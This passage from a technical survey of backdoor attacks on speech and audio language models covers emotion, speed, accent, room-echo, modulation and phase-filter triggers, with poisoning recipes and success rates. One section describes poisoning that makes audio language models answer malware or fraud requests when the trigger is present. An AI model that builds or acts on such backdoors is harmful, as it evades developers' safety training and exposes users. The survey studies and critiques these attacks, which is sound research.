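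No fixed factor describes these changes. One person's voice might rise from 110 to 160 Hz in anger at almost the same loudness, while another's rises only from 200 to 220 Hz but becomes much louder. A model therefore has to learn a looser pattern than PBSM's shift of exactly five semitones. The attacker benefits because several cues change together. Even if the model's input features discard most of the pitch, they still contain the loudness and timing.

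### EmoBack: acted emotions with false names

EmoBack, the attack by Schoof and colleagues, targets speaker identification and doesn't alter any audio. Its main source of speech is the Emotional Speech Database (ESD), in which ten English and ten Chinese speakers each perform 350 sentences in five tones (neutral, happy, angry, sad and surprised), for a total of 17,500 clips per language. The second is RAVDESS, which has 1,440 spoken clips by 24 actors in eight emotions.

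Suppose the trigger is sadness and the target is Speaker 1. The attacker deletes Speaker 1's own sad clips and relabels every other speaker's sad clips as Speaker 1. In one language of ESD, this gives 3,150 relabeled sad clips and 14,000 clips in other tones. The attacker then deletes sad clips until their share of the dataset matches the chosen poisoning rate. Schoof and colleagues describe this as deleting "a few samples", but a 10% rate keeps only about 1,560 of the 3,150 sad clips, and a 5% rate keeps about 740.

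After these steps, every sad clip in the dataset is labeled as Speaker 1. An attacker who supplies the whole dataset could arrange this, but one who contributes only a small part could not, because the other contributors' sad clips would keep their correct labels. Sadness would then be a much weaker sign of Speaker 1, just as a guitar effect is a weak trigger if many clean clips already have it.

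The table shows the range of success rates on the English half of ESD, with the least and most effective emotions.

| Network and poisoning rate | Male target | Female target |
|---|---|---|
| x-vector, 5% | 18.2% (happy) to 51.2% (sad) | 25.0% (happy) to 35.7% (sad) |
| x-vector, 10% | 52.4% (happy) to 70.7% (sad) | 59.8% (angry) to 76.3% (surprised) |
| ResNet, 10% | 77.6% (happy) to 93.8% (sad) | 80.9% (happy) to 94.7% (sad) |
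| ECAPA-TDNN, 10% | 82.0% (happy) to 94.0% (sad) | 84.1% (happy) to 95.3% (sad) |

If a model spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong names, it would give the target's name to at most 11% of the clips by chance, so the backdoor accounts for most of these successes. This backdoor needs far more poisoned data than voice conversion, which succeeded more than 90% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. Schoof and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning rates of 5% to 10% may be hard to achieve in practice.

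The most effective trigger emotion depended on the recordings. Sadness worked well in English, but in Chinese the neutral tone worked best and surprise often worked worst. On RAVDESS, sadness was among the worst triggers, and some attacks at a 5% poisoning rate never succeeded. That rate is only about 72 clips, and Schoof and colleagues suggest that the RAVDESS actors may also have expressed sadness more subtly. They think happiness and surprise make weaker triggers because the two sound alike.

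EmoBack's tests use the same speakers as its training data, as closed-set identification requires, so the training data already includes each test speaker's sad voice with the false label. The model may have learned what sadness sounds like in general, or nine separate associations, such as "Speaker 4 sounding sad is Speaker 1". Leaving one speaker's sad clips out of the training data and testing on them would show which.

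### When success and false activation are the same thing

Researchers can compare processed speech with natural speech in attacks that process recordings, but not in EmoBack, whose triggered test clips are unaltered recordings of people acting an emotion. Its success rate therefore also measures how often the backdoor fires on someone who merely sounds that way.

EmoBack's highest success rate, 98.9%, came from ECAPA-TDNN with Chinese speech, a female target and neutral speech as the trigger. Most people speak neutrally most of the time, so in ordinary use the system would identify nearly everyone as the target, and its owner would quickly notice. The benign accuracy of 99.9% did not reveal this problem because the attacker had relabelled all the neutral clips, leaving only emotional speech with correct names.

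Schoof and colleagues imagine police using speaker identification to monitor calls, and a suspect acting out the trigger emotion so that the system identifies the speaker as a non-suspect. A sad trigger suits this plan better than a neutral one, but it would also hide any other suspect who happened to be sad, which could draw attention to the fault.

### Emotion added by a converter

Unlike EmoBack, *EmoAttack* uses a transformation trigger in the usual sense, because software changes the emotion of existing recordings. The converter, StarGAN-EVC, was trained on the five emotional tones in ESD and is meant to keep the words and the speaker's voice. In most experiments, the attacker converts neutral clips to another emotion and gives them the target label.

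With 50 or 60 poisoned clips, the attack succeeded 99.92% to 99.99% of the time on four keyword spotters and two speaker models. In the same tests, PBSM and the voice-conversion attack VSVC needed 250 to 350 clips for similar results. Accuracy on clean speech fell by at most 0.75 percentage points. Ten listeners rated whether the clips kept their content and sounded normal, and the converted speech averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for clean speech.

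The victim models probably did not learn to recognise emotion. *EmoAttack* tested its converted clips with an emotion classifier, which recognised the intended emotion in only about 74% of those converted from neutral to emotional speech. A victim model that relied on the same cues as the classifier would have missed roughly a quarter of the triggered clips, but the actual victim models missed fewer than one in a thousand. Traces of the converter, present in every triggered clip, could explain the difference. The classifier may also be poor at judging one-word commands, or the converter may raise the pitch consistently without making the speech sound convincingly angry.

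As with voice conversion, controls such as genuine angry speech or neutral clips converted to neutral could separate these explanations. *EmoAttack* includes neither control, so its success rates apply only to converted speech.

In *EmoAttack*, angry and happy speech reached high success rates with the fewest poisoned clips, whereas happiness was usually EmoBack's weakest trigger in English. The clean data probably explains much of this difference. The emotion classifier classified most of *EmoAttack*'s clean clips as neutral, so any strong emotion stood out. In EmoBack, a happy trigger had to stand out from correctly labelled surprised, angry and sad speech. A large change of emotion may also leave more traces of the converter.

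### Making a language model stop refusing

The attacks by Lin and colleagues instead aim to make an audio language model answer harmful requests that developers trained it to refuse, such as a spoken question about how to commit fraud. The backdoored model still refuses these requests in an ordinary recording, but answers them when the recording carries the trigger. The attacker controls whether the model answers, but doesn't choose the words of the answer.

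Lin and colleagues built AudioSafe, a collection of 2,000 items covering nine kinds of harm, including malware, fraud and harassment. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-O on it. They applied a trigger to 5% of the AudioSafe training data, at most 100 recordings, and replaced the refusals in those examples with harmful answers. They also mixed in 1,000 examples of helpful conversation to preserve the models' ordinary abilities.

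The speed trigger is a time-stretch, like Speed Master's tempo mode. The printed formula multiplies the spacing between pieces of the recording by β. A β above 1 is labelled as faster, but it spreads the pieces out, which makes speech slower. The accent trigger changes pronunciation and prosody to match a chosen accent.

Emotion is a transformation of speech, because the difference between an angry sentence and a calm one depends on the sentence. Lin and colleagues instead class it as an additive trigger and write it as a quiet signal added to the speech. Their formulas for emotion and accent also don't specify the software or voices used. If triggered recordings had a different voice from clean ones, the models could have learned the voice rather than the emotion or accent.

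The table shows success rates on AudioSafe, with added background noise for comparison. The last column gives the share of untriggered harmful questions that the models refused, averaged over the three.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-O | Refused without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Added noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 99.3% |
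| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 98.9% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 89.6% |

Speed and emotion thus worked every time on every model. Choosing between refusing and answering is simpler than choosing one of 30 keywords, which may make such a backdoor easier to learn. The two triggers also worked with harmful questions from three other collections, with average success rates of 98.7% to 100% for speed and 93.7% to 98.0% for emotion.

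Emotion triggers needed the least poisoned data and succeeded more than 90% of the time on all three models at a poisoning rate of 3%. The success of speed triggers depended more on the model. Lin and colleagues also argue that the attack is stealthy because clean and poisoned models have similar training-loss curves. But a developer normally has no clean run to compare with, and a normal loss curve doesn't show that the recordings would sound normal to someone checking them.

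### The uneven results for accent

Accent triggers worked about twice as well on MiniCPM-O as on the two Qwen models. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how the models handle sound. They say MiniCPM-O passes continuous values from its encoder to the language model, while Qwen2-Audio first converts sound into discrete tokens. If so, the tokens might lose small differences in pronunciation, just as rounding turns both 2.1 and 2.3 into 2.

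This explanation is plausible but untested. The three systems differ in their training data and language models as well as their encoders, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Training on transcription may also matter, because it rewards a model for treating different pronunciations of a word as the same word. A model trained on many examples of the trigger accent might have learned to ignore it.

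Accent is also a less consistent trigger than speed. An accent that turns "th" into "d" changes "this" and "that" but not "bank account", while slowing a recording changes every sound in it. Attack success rose roughly in line with the poisoning rate on all three models, so the attack might work better on the Qwen models at poisoning rates above 5%.

The accent backdoor barely worked on the other question collections. On AdvBench, the models answered 53.0% of accented questions harmfully, but they also failed to refuse 45.3% of questions without the accent. On JailbreakBench, the figures were 52.0% and 45.0%. If most of those failures to refuse were harmful answers, the accent added only seven or eight percentage points. On MaliciousInstruct, the models answered 8.0% of accented questions harmfully and failed to refuse 19.3% of questions without the accent. Poisoning with accented speech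 seems mainly to have made the models less reliable at refusing unfamiliar questions, with or without the accent.

### What an encoder trained for words still carries

An audio language model starts with an encoder, which turns the recording into a sequence of vectors. A smaller network called a connector adapts these vectors for the language model, which writes the answer. If the encoder kept only the words, the language model would receive the same input whether a question was asked sadly or cheerfully, and emotion could not be a trigger unless poisoning changed the encoder.

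Speaking rate is hard to lose at this stage. If an encoder outputs one vector for every 40 milliseconds of sound, a five-second question produces 125 vectors, and the same question slowed to 6.25 seconds produces about 156. Each word now takes up more vectors, so the sequence preserves the rate even if no single vector describes it. Volume is easier to lose because the usual normalisation removes it, which would explain why the volume trigger failed.

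In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used four different encoders to build models that report a speaker's words, emotion, age and gender. The table shows how well the unpoisoned models did on CREMA-D, a collection of sentences acted in six emotions.

| Encoder | Emotion correct | Average error in age |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 61.5% | 6.0 years |
| WavLM | 61.2% | 9.3 years |
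| HuBERT | 57.7% | 7.5 years |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 44.6% | 10.3 years |

Random guessing among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time. Whisper, which was trained on speech paired with text, did best on both measures, so training an encoder to recognize words doesn't prevent it from carrying information about emotion. However, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned all of Whisper's encoder layers and the top 15 layers of the others for these tasks, so the scores show what the encoders can learn to keep rather than what they keep when first released. Fine-tuning on poisoned data could likewise teach an encoder to preserve a trigger, if the victim trains the encoder. Fortier and colleagues did not test accent.

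### Which component holds the backdoor

Fortier and colleagues also traced a backdoor through the components of a model with a WavLM encoder. Their trigger was a 220-millisecond typewriter click, about as loud as the speech. Because the click was added to the speech rather than made by transforming it, the results apply to transformations only by analogy. In one attack, the click made the model report that the speaker was angry. In another, repeated clicks made it output a fixed sentence instead of the transcript.

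They first trained one component at a time on poisoned data, with clean versions of the other two. They then took each component from a fully poisoned model, froze it, and trained the rest on clean data, as a developer might after downloading a compromised encoder. The table shows the success rates.

| Component | Only this one learns from poisoned data: transcript | Only this one learns from poisoned data: emotion | Poisoned and then reused: transcript | Poisoned and then reused: emotion |
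|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0% | 57.1% | 0% | 17.2% |

Poisoning the encoder alone was almost enough to implant either backdoor, while poisoning the language model alone was the least effective. Keeping the encoder clean still did not protect the system, because each attack succeeded 91.0% of the time when the connector and language model were both trained on poisoned data.

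A reused encoder passed on the emotion backdoor but not the transcript backdoor. Fortier and colleagues suggest that clean training corrects a false transcript because the recording clearly contradicts it, whereas many recordings could sound either fearful or angry. The lower figures for reused connectors and language models may partly reflect ordinary mistakes, since even the clean WavLM model got the emotion wrong in 39% of cases.

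Speed and emotion triggers might depend less on the encoder than a click does. Adding the click barely changed a clean encoder's vectors, so later components had little to detect. But a clean encoder probably already represents timing, and one trained to report emotion must also represent emotion. The connector or language model could learn the backdoor by attaching a new meaning to information it already receives. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with slowed or emotional speech and comparing the rows for the language model. A transformation also covers the whole recording, so unlike the click, it would not need repeating to affect a transcript.

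### Genuine anger, fast talkers and real accents

None of these papers measures how common its triggers are in everyday speech, and some triggers are much more common than others. Most speech is emotionally neutral, and loudness changes whenever someone moves closer to the microphone. People often speak moderately faster or slower than usual, but rarely at half or twice their usual rate. Anger is less common than neutral speech, but people do get angry with devices that mishear them. If real anger activated a keyword spotter's backdoor, a user who shouted "stop" after being ignored could trigger the "go" command.

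Accent differs from emotional tone and speaking rate because particular people have it almost every time they speak. Suppose one in twenty users of an assistant has the trigger accent, and their natural speech triggers the backdoor as reliably as the altered recordings did on MiniCPM-O. The model would answer about 78% of their harmful questions, but in a safety test with representative voices, the overall refusal rate would fall by only about four points. Ordinary use would not reveal the backdoor, because the model answers harmless questions with or without the trigger. To detect it, testers would have to ask harmful questions in that accent.

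Lin and colleagues do not report such a test, nor do they report one with people who naturally talk fast or sound upset. Their high refusal rates on AudioSafe show only that the speed and emotion backdoors stayed inactive on the collection's ordinary recordings. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which studies backdoors activated by a speaker's own voice, notes that the attacks by Lin and colleagues and by Fortier and colleagues both require the attacker to modify the audio when using the model.

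Earlier results don't settle whether natural speech would activate the triggers in *Hidden in the Noise*. EmoBack responds to real emotional speech because its model was trained on real recordings. The voice-conversion backdoor VCAttack was trained on converted speech and never activated on real recordings of the person it imitated. Asking people who have the trigger accent, or who talk fast, to read the AudioSafe questions aloud would test the *Hidden in the Noise* triggers directly.

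## Reverberation, modulation and phase filters

An attacker who uses a room's echo as the trigger can activate a backdoor by talking normally, because the room changes the speech before it reaches the microphone. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents such an attack, called TrojanRoom. Two other kinds of trigger need software. One slowly raises and lowers the volume of speech, and the other, GDBACK, delays some frequencies by a few milliseconds. The GDBACK experiments give the clearest evidence so far of what a model learns from a transformation.

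### How a room changes speech

Sound travels from a speaker's mouth to a microphone both directly and by bouncing off the walls, floor and furniture. The echoes arrive later and are usually weaker. If someone made an extremely short click, the microphone would record the click followed by its echoes. This recording is called the room impulse response.

Each sample of a speech recording acts like a click of a different size, and the microphone picks up the sum of all their echoes. If x is the speech and h is the impulse response, the result is

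y[n] = h[0]x[n] + h[1]x[n − 1] + h[2]x[n − 2] + …

This operation is called convolution. Suppose the speech is (4, 2, −2) and the impulse response is (1, 0.5, 0.25), so each sample has two echoes.

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 4 | 2 | −2 | | |
| First echo, half as strong | | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Second echo, a quarter as strong | | | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
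| At the microphone | 4 | 4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Three samples of speech become five because the echoes continue after the speech ends. At 16,000 samples per second, a one-second impulse response has 16,000 values instead of three. The studio reverb in JingleBack is an artificial version of the same process.

Engineers describe how long a room echoes by its RT60, the time sound takes to fade by 60 decibels, or to a millionth of its energy. TrojanRoom estimates it with Eyring's formula,

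RT60 = 24 ln(10) V / (−c S ln(1 − α))

where V is the room's volume, S is the total area of its surfaces, c is the speed of sound and α is the average share of sound energy that the surfaces absorb. A room of 6 by 5 by 3 metres whose surfaces absorb 10% has an RT60 of about 1.1 seconds. Carpets and curtains that raised the average to 20% would reduce it to about half a second.

### Teaching a model to recognise one room

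Measuring a room's impulse response requires playing test sounds in the room, which would attract attention. The attacker in TrojanRoom instead notes the room's size, its wall materials and the device's position. A generative network trained on impulse responses from many other rooms uses these details to produce synthetic responses for the target room.

The attacker then picks a source class, such as a command or speaker outside the system's normal list. They convolve recordings from that class with the synthetic responses and label the results with the target class. They convolve the other training recordings with real responses from other rooms and keep the correct labels. Developers often add reverberation to training data to make their models work in echoing rooms, so the poisoned recordings do not look unusual.

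The correctly labelled recordings make the trigger specific to the target room. If only the poisoned recordings had an echo, the model could learn to assign the target label to any recording with an echo. Here many recordings with an echo have other labels, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the target room. An attacker who can only contribute data therefore depends partly on the developer using reverberation from a variety of rooms.

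Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data and tested the attack in five rooms by playing speech through a loudspeaker. Average success rates were 92.85% to 98.52% on three keyword spotters and 97.41% to 100% on three speaker models. Benign accuracy fell by at most 2.65 percentage points. Poisoning with responses from random rooms worked poorly, which confirms that the synthetic responses resembled the target rooms in some way that affected the attack's success.

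To find out how specific the trigger was, they added five more rooms, each similar in size and materials to one of the originals. They trained one model on each room's response and tested each model with all ten responses. The table shows the average results.

| Where the test speech came from | Keyword spotter | Speaker model |
|---|---|---|
| The room used in training | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| The similar room | 50.7% | 68.1% |
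| The eight other rooms | 18.6% | 14.2% |

The models had learned much more than whether an echo was present, but they confused some rooms. One pair was so alike that a speaker backdoor trained on either room succeeded 91.7% of the time in the other. Adding or removing chairs made little difference to the success rate, but rearranging the desks and chairs lowered it a lot. The models probably relied on the detailed pattern of echoes, since moving the same furniture around should not change the RT60 much.

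The speaker's position also changes the echoes. Across 41 positions in one room, the attack's success rate on a keyword spotter ranged from 63.4% to 97.8%. The rate was lower near the microphone, where the direct sound is much stronger than the echoes.

### Who else could activate it

All speech in the target room picks up the room's echo, so TrojanRoom relies on the source class to keep the backdoor from firing on ordinary users. The evidence that this works is incomplete. For the main tests, Chen and colleagues reused a setup that played untriggered speech only 20 centimetres from the microphone, where the room adds little echo. Benign accuracy measured this way would not show how the model classifies speech from an ordinary user across the room.

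Five volunteers whose voices were not in the training data also spoke to the models from 1.5 metres away, without a loudspeaker. They activated the backdoors in the speaker models 85.71% to 100% of the time and those in the keyword spotters 43.39% to 95.05%. This helps an attacker, who does not have to sound like anyone in particular, but it suggests that the speaker backdoors respond to unenrolled people in general. If so, a visitor who spoke to the device could be identified as the target by accident.

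The echo is at least hard to notice. When 30 people tried to pick out poisoned clips, they flagged 21.67% of those with the room's echo, compared with 49.54% to 86.66% of those with four kinds of added sound. The paper does not report how often they flagged clean clips, so it is unclear how much of the 21.67% was guessing.

### Slow changes in loudness and frequency

In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai and colleagues present two attacks on speaker identification. The amplitude-based speech modulation attack (ASMA) multiplies the waveform by a slowly changing factor,

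A(t) = a + b sin(2πnt/T)

where T is the length of the recording, n is the number of cycles, a is the average factor and b is how far it rises and falls. In the main experiments, the factor moves between 0.3 and 2.0 three times per recording, so a is 1.15 and b is 0.85. A three-second clip reaches double its original amplitude after a quarter of a second, falls to 0.3 times the original half a second later, and repeats this every second. The loudest and quietest points differ by about 16.5 decibels, in addition to the natural ups and downs of speech.

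Like a change of volume, ASMA adds the same value to every band of a log mel spectrogram at any given moment. This value is 2 ln A(t), which ranges from −2.41 to 1.39 over a cycle. Two recordings of the same length receive nearly the same added pattern, whatever words they contain. Normalising a recording's overall volume doesn't remove this pattern, because the loudness still rises and falls within the recording.

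The frequency-based attack (FSMA) uses a sine wave whose frequency rises from 1 to 4 Hz, falls back to 1 and rises again. Cai and colleagues say that it simulates variations in pitch, but also that it works by simple multiplication in the time domain. Multiplying speech by such a slow sine wave would change its loudness but barely affect its pitch. It would also briefly silence a three-second clip about 15 times, each time the sine wave crosses zero. To vary the pitch, the software would have to stretch and squeeze the waveform slightly, as a vibrato effect does. The equations do not define the exact operation, so the FSMA results may be for a trigger that changes loudness or one that changes pitch.

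In the original tests on four speaker models and two datasets, with a poisoning rate of 5%, FSMA succeeded 97.05% to 99.23% of the time and ASMA 94.76% to 97.98%. Benign accuracy fell by at most 1.84 points. Stronger modulation worked better. Narrowing ASMA's range from 1.7 to 0.7 lowered its success rate on LibriSpeech to between 83.23% and 88.76%.

With clean labels and 9% of the samples poisoned, the average success rate was 77% for FSMA and 76% for ASMA. It is unclear what the 9% is a share of, because all the poisoned samples came from the target speaker, and one person is unlikely to supply 9% of a dataset with many speakers. When the triggered speech was played through a computer speaker, the average success rates were 83% for FSMA and 81% for ASMA.

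Thirty listeners judged 96.6% of the ASMA clips and 90.6% of the FSMA clips to be natural. The paper's text reports over 95% for both attacks, which contradicts its FSMA result.

Xiong and colleagues re-tested ASMA with the same range, number of cycles and poisoning rate, and it did much worse on most models.

| Model and data | Original test of ASMA | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 95.75% | 97.83% |
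| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 95.11% | 91.71% |
| x-vector, LibriSpeech | 94.76% | 84.53% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb1 | 97.98% | 81.59% |
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 96.62% | 61.27% |
| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 96.39% | 84.60% |

The average fell from 96.1% to 83.6%. The length of the recordings may be one reason. ASMA fixes the number of cycles per recording, so each cycle lasts one second in the three-second segments of the re-test but would last five seconds in a 15-second recording. Cai and colleagues don't state the length they used. Differences in training could also have contributed, as with Speed Master, where the same two groups also got different results. ASMA can work as a trigger, but its success rate seems to depend on details that the original paper leaves out.

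### A filter that delays some frequencies

GDBACK changes the phase of speech. Two earlier attacks, PhaseBack and StealthPhase, overwrite part of each recording's phase with a fixed pattern, much as an additive trigger inserts the same sound every time. GDBACK instead passes every recording through the same filter, so the output phase still depends on the speech:

output phase = original phase + phase shift of the filter

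The filter is an all-pass filter, the type that also blurs the echoes in JingleBack's reverb. Xiong and colleagues use the equation

A(z) = (r² − 2r cos(ω) z⁻¹ + z⁻²) / (1 − 2r cos(ω) z⁻¹ + r² z⁻²)

where z⁻¹ stands for a delay of one sample. The top and bottom contain the same coefficients in opposite order, which is what keeps the strength of every frequency unchanged. ω is 2πf/s, with f the centre frequency and s the sampling rate. The attacker chooses three parameters:

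- the centre frequency f, around which the delay is longest
- the pole radius r, a number between 0 and 1 (values closer to 1 make the delay longer and confine it to a narrower band)
- the number of times K that the speech passes through the filter

The main experiments used f = 4,000 Hz, r = 0.9 and K = 10, with speech sampled at 16,000 Hz. The cosine is then zero, and each pass through the filter reduces to

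y[n] = 0.81x[n] + x[n − 2] − 0.81y[n − 2]

With these settings, the delay at the centre frequency is

K × ((1 + r)/(1 − r) + (1 − r)/(1 + r)) samples

which comes to 190.5 samples, or 11.9 milliseconds. The delay is only about 2.7 milliseconds at 3,500 and 4,500 Hz, and close to zero at the lowest frequencies. The filter therefore makes sounds near 4,000 Hz arrive slightly later than the rest of the speech.

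For models that take spectral features, this delay moves the energy near 4,000 Hz later by about one window, so the trigger appears as a small lag in a few frequency bands.

The table compares GDBACK's success rates at a poisoning rate of 5% with those of the two attacks that use fixed phase patterns.

| Model and data | GDBACK | PhaseBack | StealthPhase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | 99.70% | 99.12% | 73.87% |
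| ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | 94.66% | 95.13% | 59.42% |
| x-vector, LibriSpeech | 98.71% | 96.75% | 87.71% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb1 | 97.82% | 95.83% | 62.49% |
| RawNet3, LibriSpeech | 94.89% | 91.33% | 77.32% |
| RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 | 96.24% | 65.34% | 95.73% |

GDBACK was the most consistent of the three, and benign accuracy never fell by more than 0.85 points. With five different target speakers, its success rate on ECAPA-TDNN ranged from 95.57% to 99.70%. Poisoning rates below 5% gave weaker results on several combinations of model and dataset.

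The filter also did little measurable damage to the speech. Filtered speech scored 4.03 out of 5 on the UTMOS quality predictor, compared with 4.08 for clean speech, and a transcription system's word error rate rose only from 6.48% to 6.73%. Xiong and colleagues did not ask listeners whether they could hear the delay.

### Testing what the model learned

Pitch shifters, vocoders and voice converters leave traces that a model might learn instead of the intended change. Xiong and colleagues tested this by giving the same backdoored ECAPA-TDNN different versions of 1,000 recordings from people other than the target.

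| Version of the recordings | Identified as the target |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20% |
| Only the filter's change to the phase | 99.80% |
| Only the filter's change to the strength of the frequencies | 0.30% |
| Filtered, with the filter then inverted | 0.10% |

The phase change alone was enough to activate the backdoor. An ideal all-pass filter does not alter the strengths, so the third version should be almost the same as the clean speech. The low figure in that row is mainly evidence that the filter worked as designed.

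The inverted filter is the more informative control because it undoes the delay but adds more processing. If the model had learned to recognise a by-product of processing, such as rounding errors, these recordings should still have activated the backdoor. They did so in only one case out of 1,000, less often than the clean recordings. None of the earlier papers on pitch, rhythm or voice conversion reports an equivalent test, which would undo the transformation but keep the by-products of processing. Such a test would be difficult for voice conversion, which discards part of the original recording.

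"Phase" is still a broad description of what the model learned. Since ECAPA-TDNN takes spectral features, it may have learned only to detect late-arriving energy in a few frequency bands. RawNet3 takes the waveform and might use finer phase details, but the interventions did not cover RawNet3.

### Narrow in frequency, tolerant of strength

Xiong and colleagues also changed the filter's parameters after training. Moving the centre frequency by 500 Hz almost completely disabled the backdoor:

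| Centre frequency used in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000 Hz | 0.00% |
| 3,500 Hz | 0.90% |
| 4,000 Hz (as in training) | 98.70% |
| 4,500 Hz | 1.50% |
| 5,000 Hz | 0.00% |

The attack worked over a broad range of centre frequencies, not only at 4,000 Hz, when the researchers trained a new model for each frequency and tested it at that same frequency. Each model learned to respond to the band in which its own poisoned recordings were delayed.

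For the other two parameters, however, weakening the filter disabled the backdoor, while making it stronger than in training did not. The next table arranges these results by the filter's delay at 4,000 Hz, calculated from its equation.

| Pole radius r | Passes K | Delay at 4,000 Hz | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.1 ms | 0.00% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.4 ms | 0.60% |
| 0.70 | 10 | 3.7 ms | 1.90% |
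| 0.90 | 4 | 4.8 ms | 16.60% |
| 0.80 | 10 | 5.7 ms | 39.20% |
| 0.90 | 6 | 7.1 ms | 67.90% |
| 0.85 | 10 | 7.8 ms | 85.30% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9.5 ms | 94.40% |
| 0.90 (as in training) | 10 | 11.9 ms | 98.70% |
| 0.90 | 12 | 14.3 ms | 99.80% |
| 0.90 | 14 | 16.7 ms | 99.90% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 24.4 ms | 99.70% |
| 0.98 | 10 | 61.9 ms | 95.70% |

The success rate rises steadily with the delay up to 16.7 milliseconds, regardless of which parameter produced the delay. The trigger seems to work once sounds near 4,000 Hz are delayed enough, and it goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at around six or seven milliseconds. The slight decline at r = 0.98 may occur because that filter delays a much narrower band of frequencies.

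The same account explains the sharp tuning. A filter centred on 3,500 or 4,500 Hz delays sounds at 4,000 Hz by only about 2.7 milliseconds, and delays of roughly that size produced success rates between 0.6% and 1.9% in the other tests. Delaying only the band around 4,000 Hz by different amounts, without an all-pass filter, would test this more directly.

Researchers often call a transformation a global trigger because it affects the whole recording. GDBACK's filter runs from beginning to end, but the backdoor depends on a frequency band only a few hundred hertz wide, so a global trigger can still be very specific. This specificity can also be one-sided, since stronger versions of the filter also activated the backdoor in a model trained on only one strength. Speed and pitch triggers need separate tests to show whether they behave the same way.

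### Noise, echoes and loudspeakers

Changing the volume by 20% or shifting the recording by 80 milliseconds barely affected GDBACK. The shift delays every frequency equally, so sounds near 4,000 Hz keep the same timing relative to the others.

Background sounds and echoes harmed ordinary speaker identification far more than they harmed the backdoor. The table gives results for ECAPA-TDNN on LibriSpeech. The decibel figures show how much louder the speech was than the interference.

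| Condition | Benign accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Noise, 20 dB | 81.7% | 99.1% |
| Noise, 5 dB | 45.8% | 98.2% |
| Other speech, 5 dB | 49.2% | 88.2% |
| Music, 5 dB | 28.7% | 97.0% |
| Echo, RT60 of 0.2 seconds | 83.2% | 96.2% |
| Echo, RT60 of 0.8 seconds | 40.2% | 82.0% |

With loud music, the model failed to identify most ordinary speakers but still labelled 97% of the triggered recordings as the target. Part of this apparent robustness could be a bias towards the target. With 251 equally represented speakers, each would supply about 0.4% of the training data, whereas the poisoned recordings give the target another 5%. When a voice is too obscured to identify, the model may default to the most common label in its training data. This bias could be measured by counting how many noisy recordings without the trigger are labelled as the target,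 but Xiong and colleagues report that count only for clean speech.

They also played 200 triggered recordings per model through a smartphone and recorded them on a computer one metre away. The success rate fell from 100% to 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN and from 96.0% to 78.0% on RawNet3, but rose from 98.5% to 99.0% on x-vector. Loudspeakers and rooms alter the fine phase of a waveform, which RawNet3 receives and the other two models mostly do not. A lag of about one window near 4,000 Hz could survive those alterations more easily. That would explain why the phase trigger worked better in a real room on the models that discard more of the phase.

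## A speaker's own unaltered voice as the trigger

Most of the triggers described so far require someone to process a recording, and the rest require a person to act out an emotion or speak in a particular room. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London built a backdoor that fires when the victim, rather than the attacker, speaks in their own unaltered voice. In the main experiment, a model transcribes other people's speech but outputs "I am hacked" when the speaker is the actor Judi Dench.

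### A timbre trigger with nothing to convert

A voice-conversion trigger has the form F(x) = G(x, s), where the converter G gives recording x the voice of speaker s. If s is already the person talking, a perfect converter would have nothing to change, and the trigger becomes

F(x) = x

The speaker's own voice is therefore the limiting case of a timbre trigger. It was not obvious that it would work, because the backdoor that Ye and colleagues trained on converted speech never fired on genuine recordings of the same people.

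Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had already described triggers of this kind for images and text in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020). They call them semantic triggers, and their examples are a rare car colour and a certain combination of words. Such inputs must be rare, and one person's speech easily meets that condition.

Krčo and colleagues believe their backdoor is the first triggered by a person's unmodified natural speech. They list the emotion attack EmoBack among those in which the attacker converts the audio, but EmoBack also used unaltered recordings, in which people acted an emotion.

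The attacker needs more control during training but none afterwards. They must be able to fine-tune the model's weights, as a dishonest model supplier or an employee with access to the training pipeline could, and they need some public recordings of the target. Krčo and colleagues say earlier audio backdoors made the same assumption, but most of the attacks covered so far assume only that the attacker can alter part of the training data. The people at risk are those who use a speech model exactly as supplied, since further fine-tuning on clean audio removed the backdoor from Whisper.

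### Two phases of fine-tuning

Training a model for transcription does little to make the speaker's identity prominent in its internal representations, but does not remove it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that identity became harder to read from the later layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, but accuracy never fell to chance. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of 20 speakers was talking from the layers of an ordinary small Whisper model. Accuracy was 97.5% from the best layer and 92.0% from the last.

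Phase 1 of the attack makes identity more prominent. The attacker attaches a temporary classifier to the end of the encoder and trains the model on audiobook recordings by 251 readers. The model has to transcribe each recording while the classifier names the reader. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L(transcription) + 0.3 × L(speaker)

where each L measures the errors on one task. After 4,000 training steps the attacker discards the classifier, which leaves a model with its original structure.

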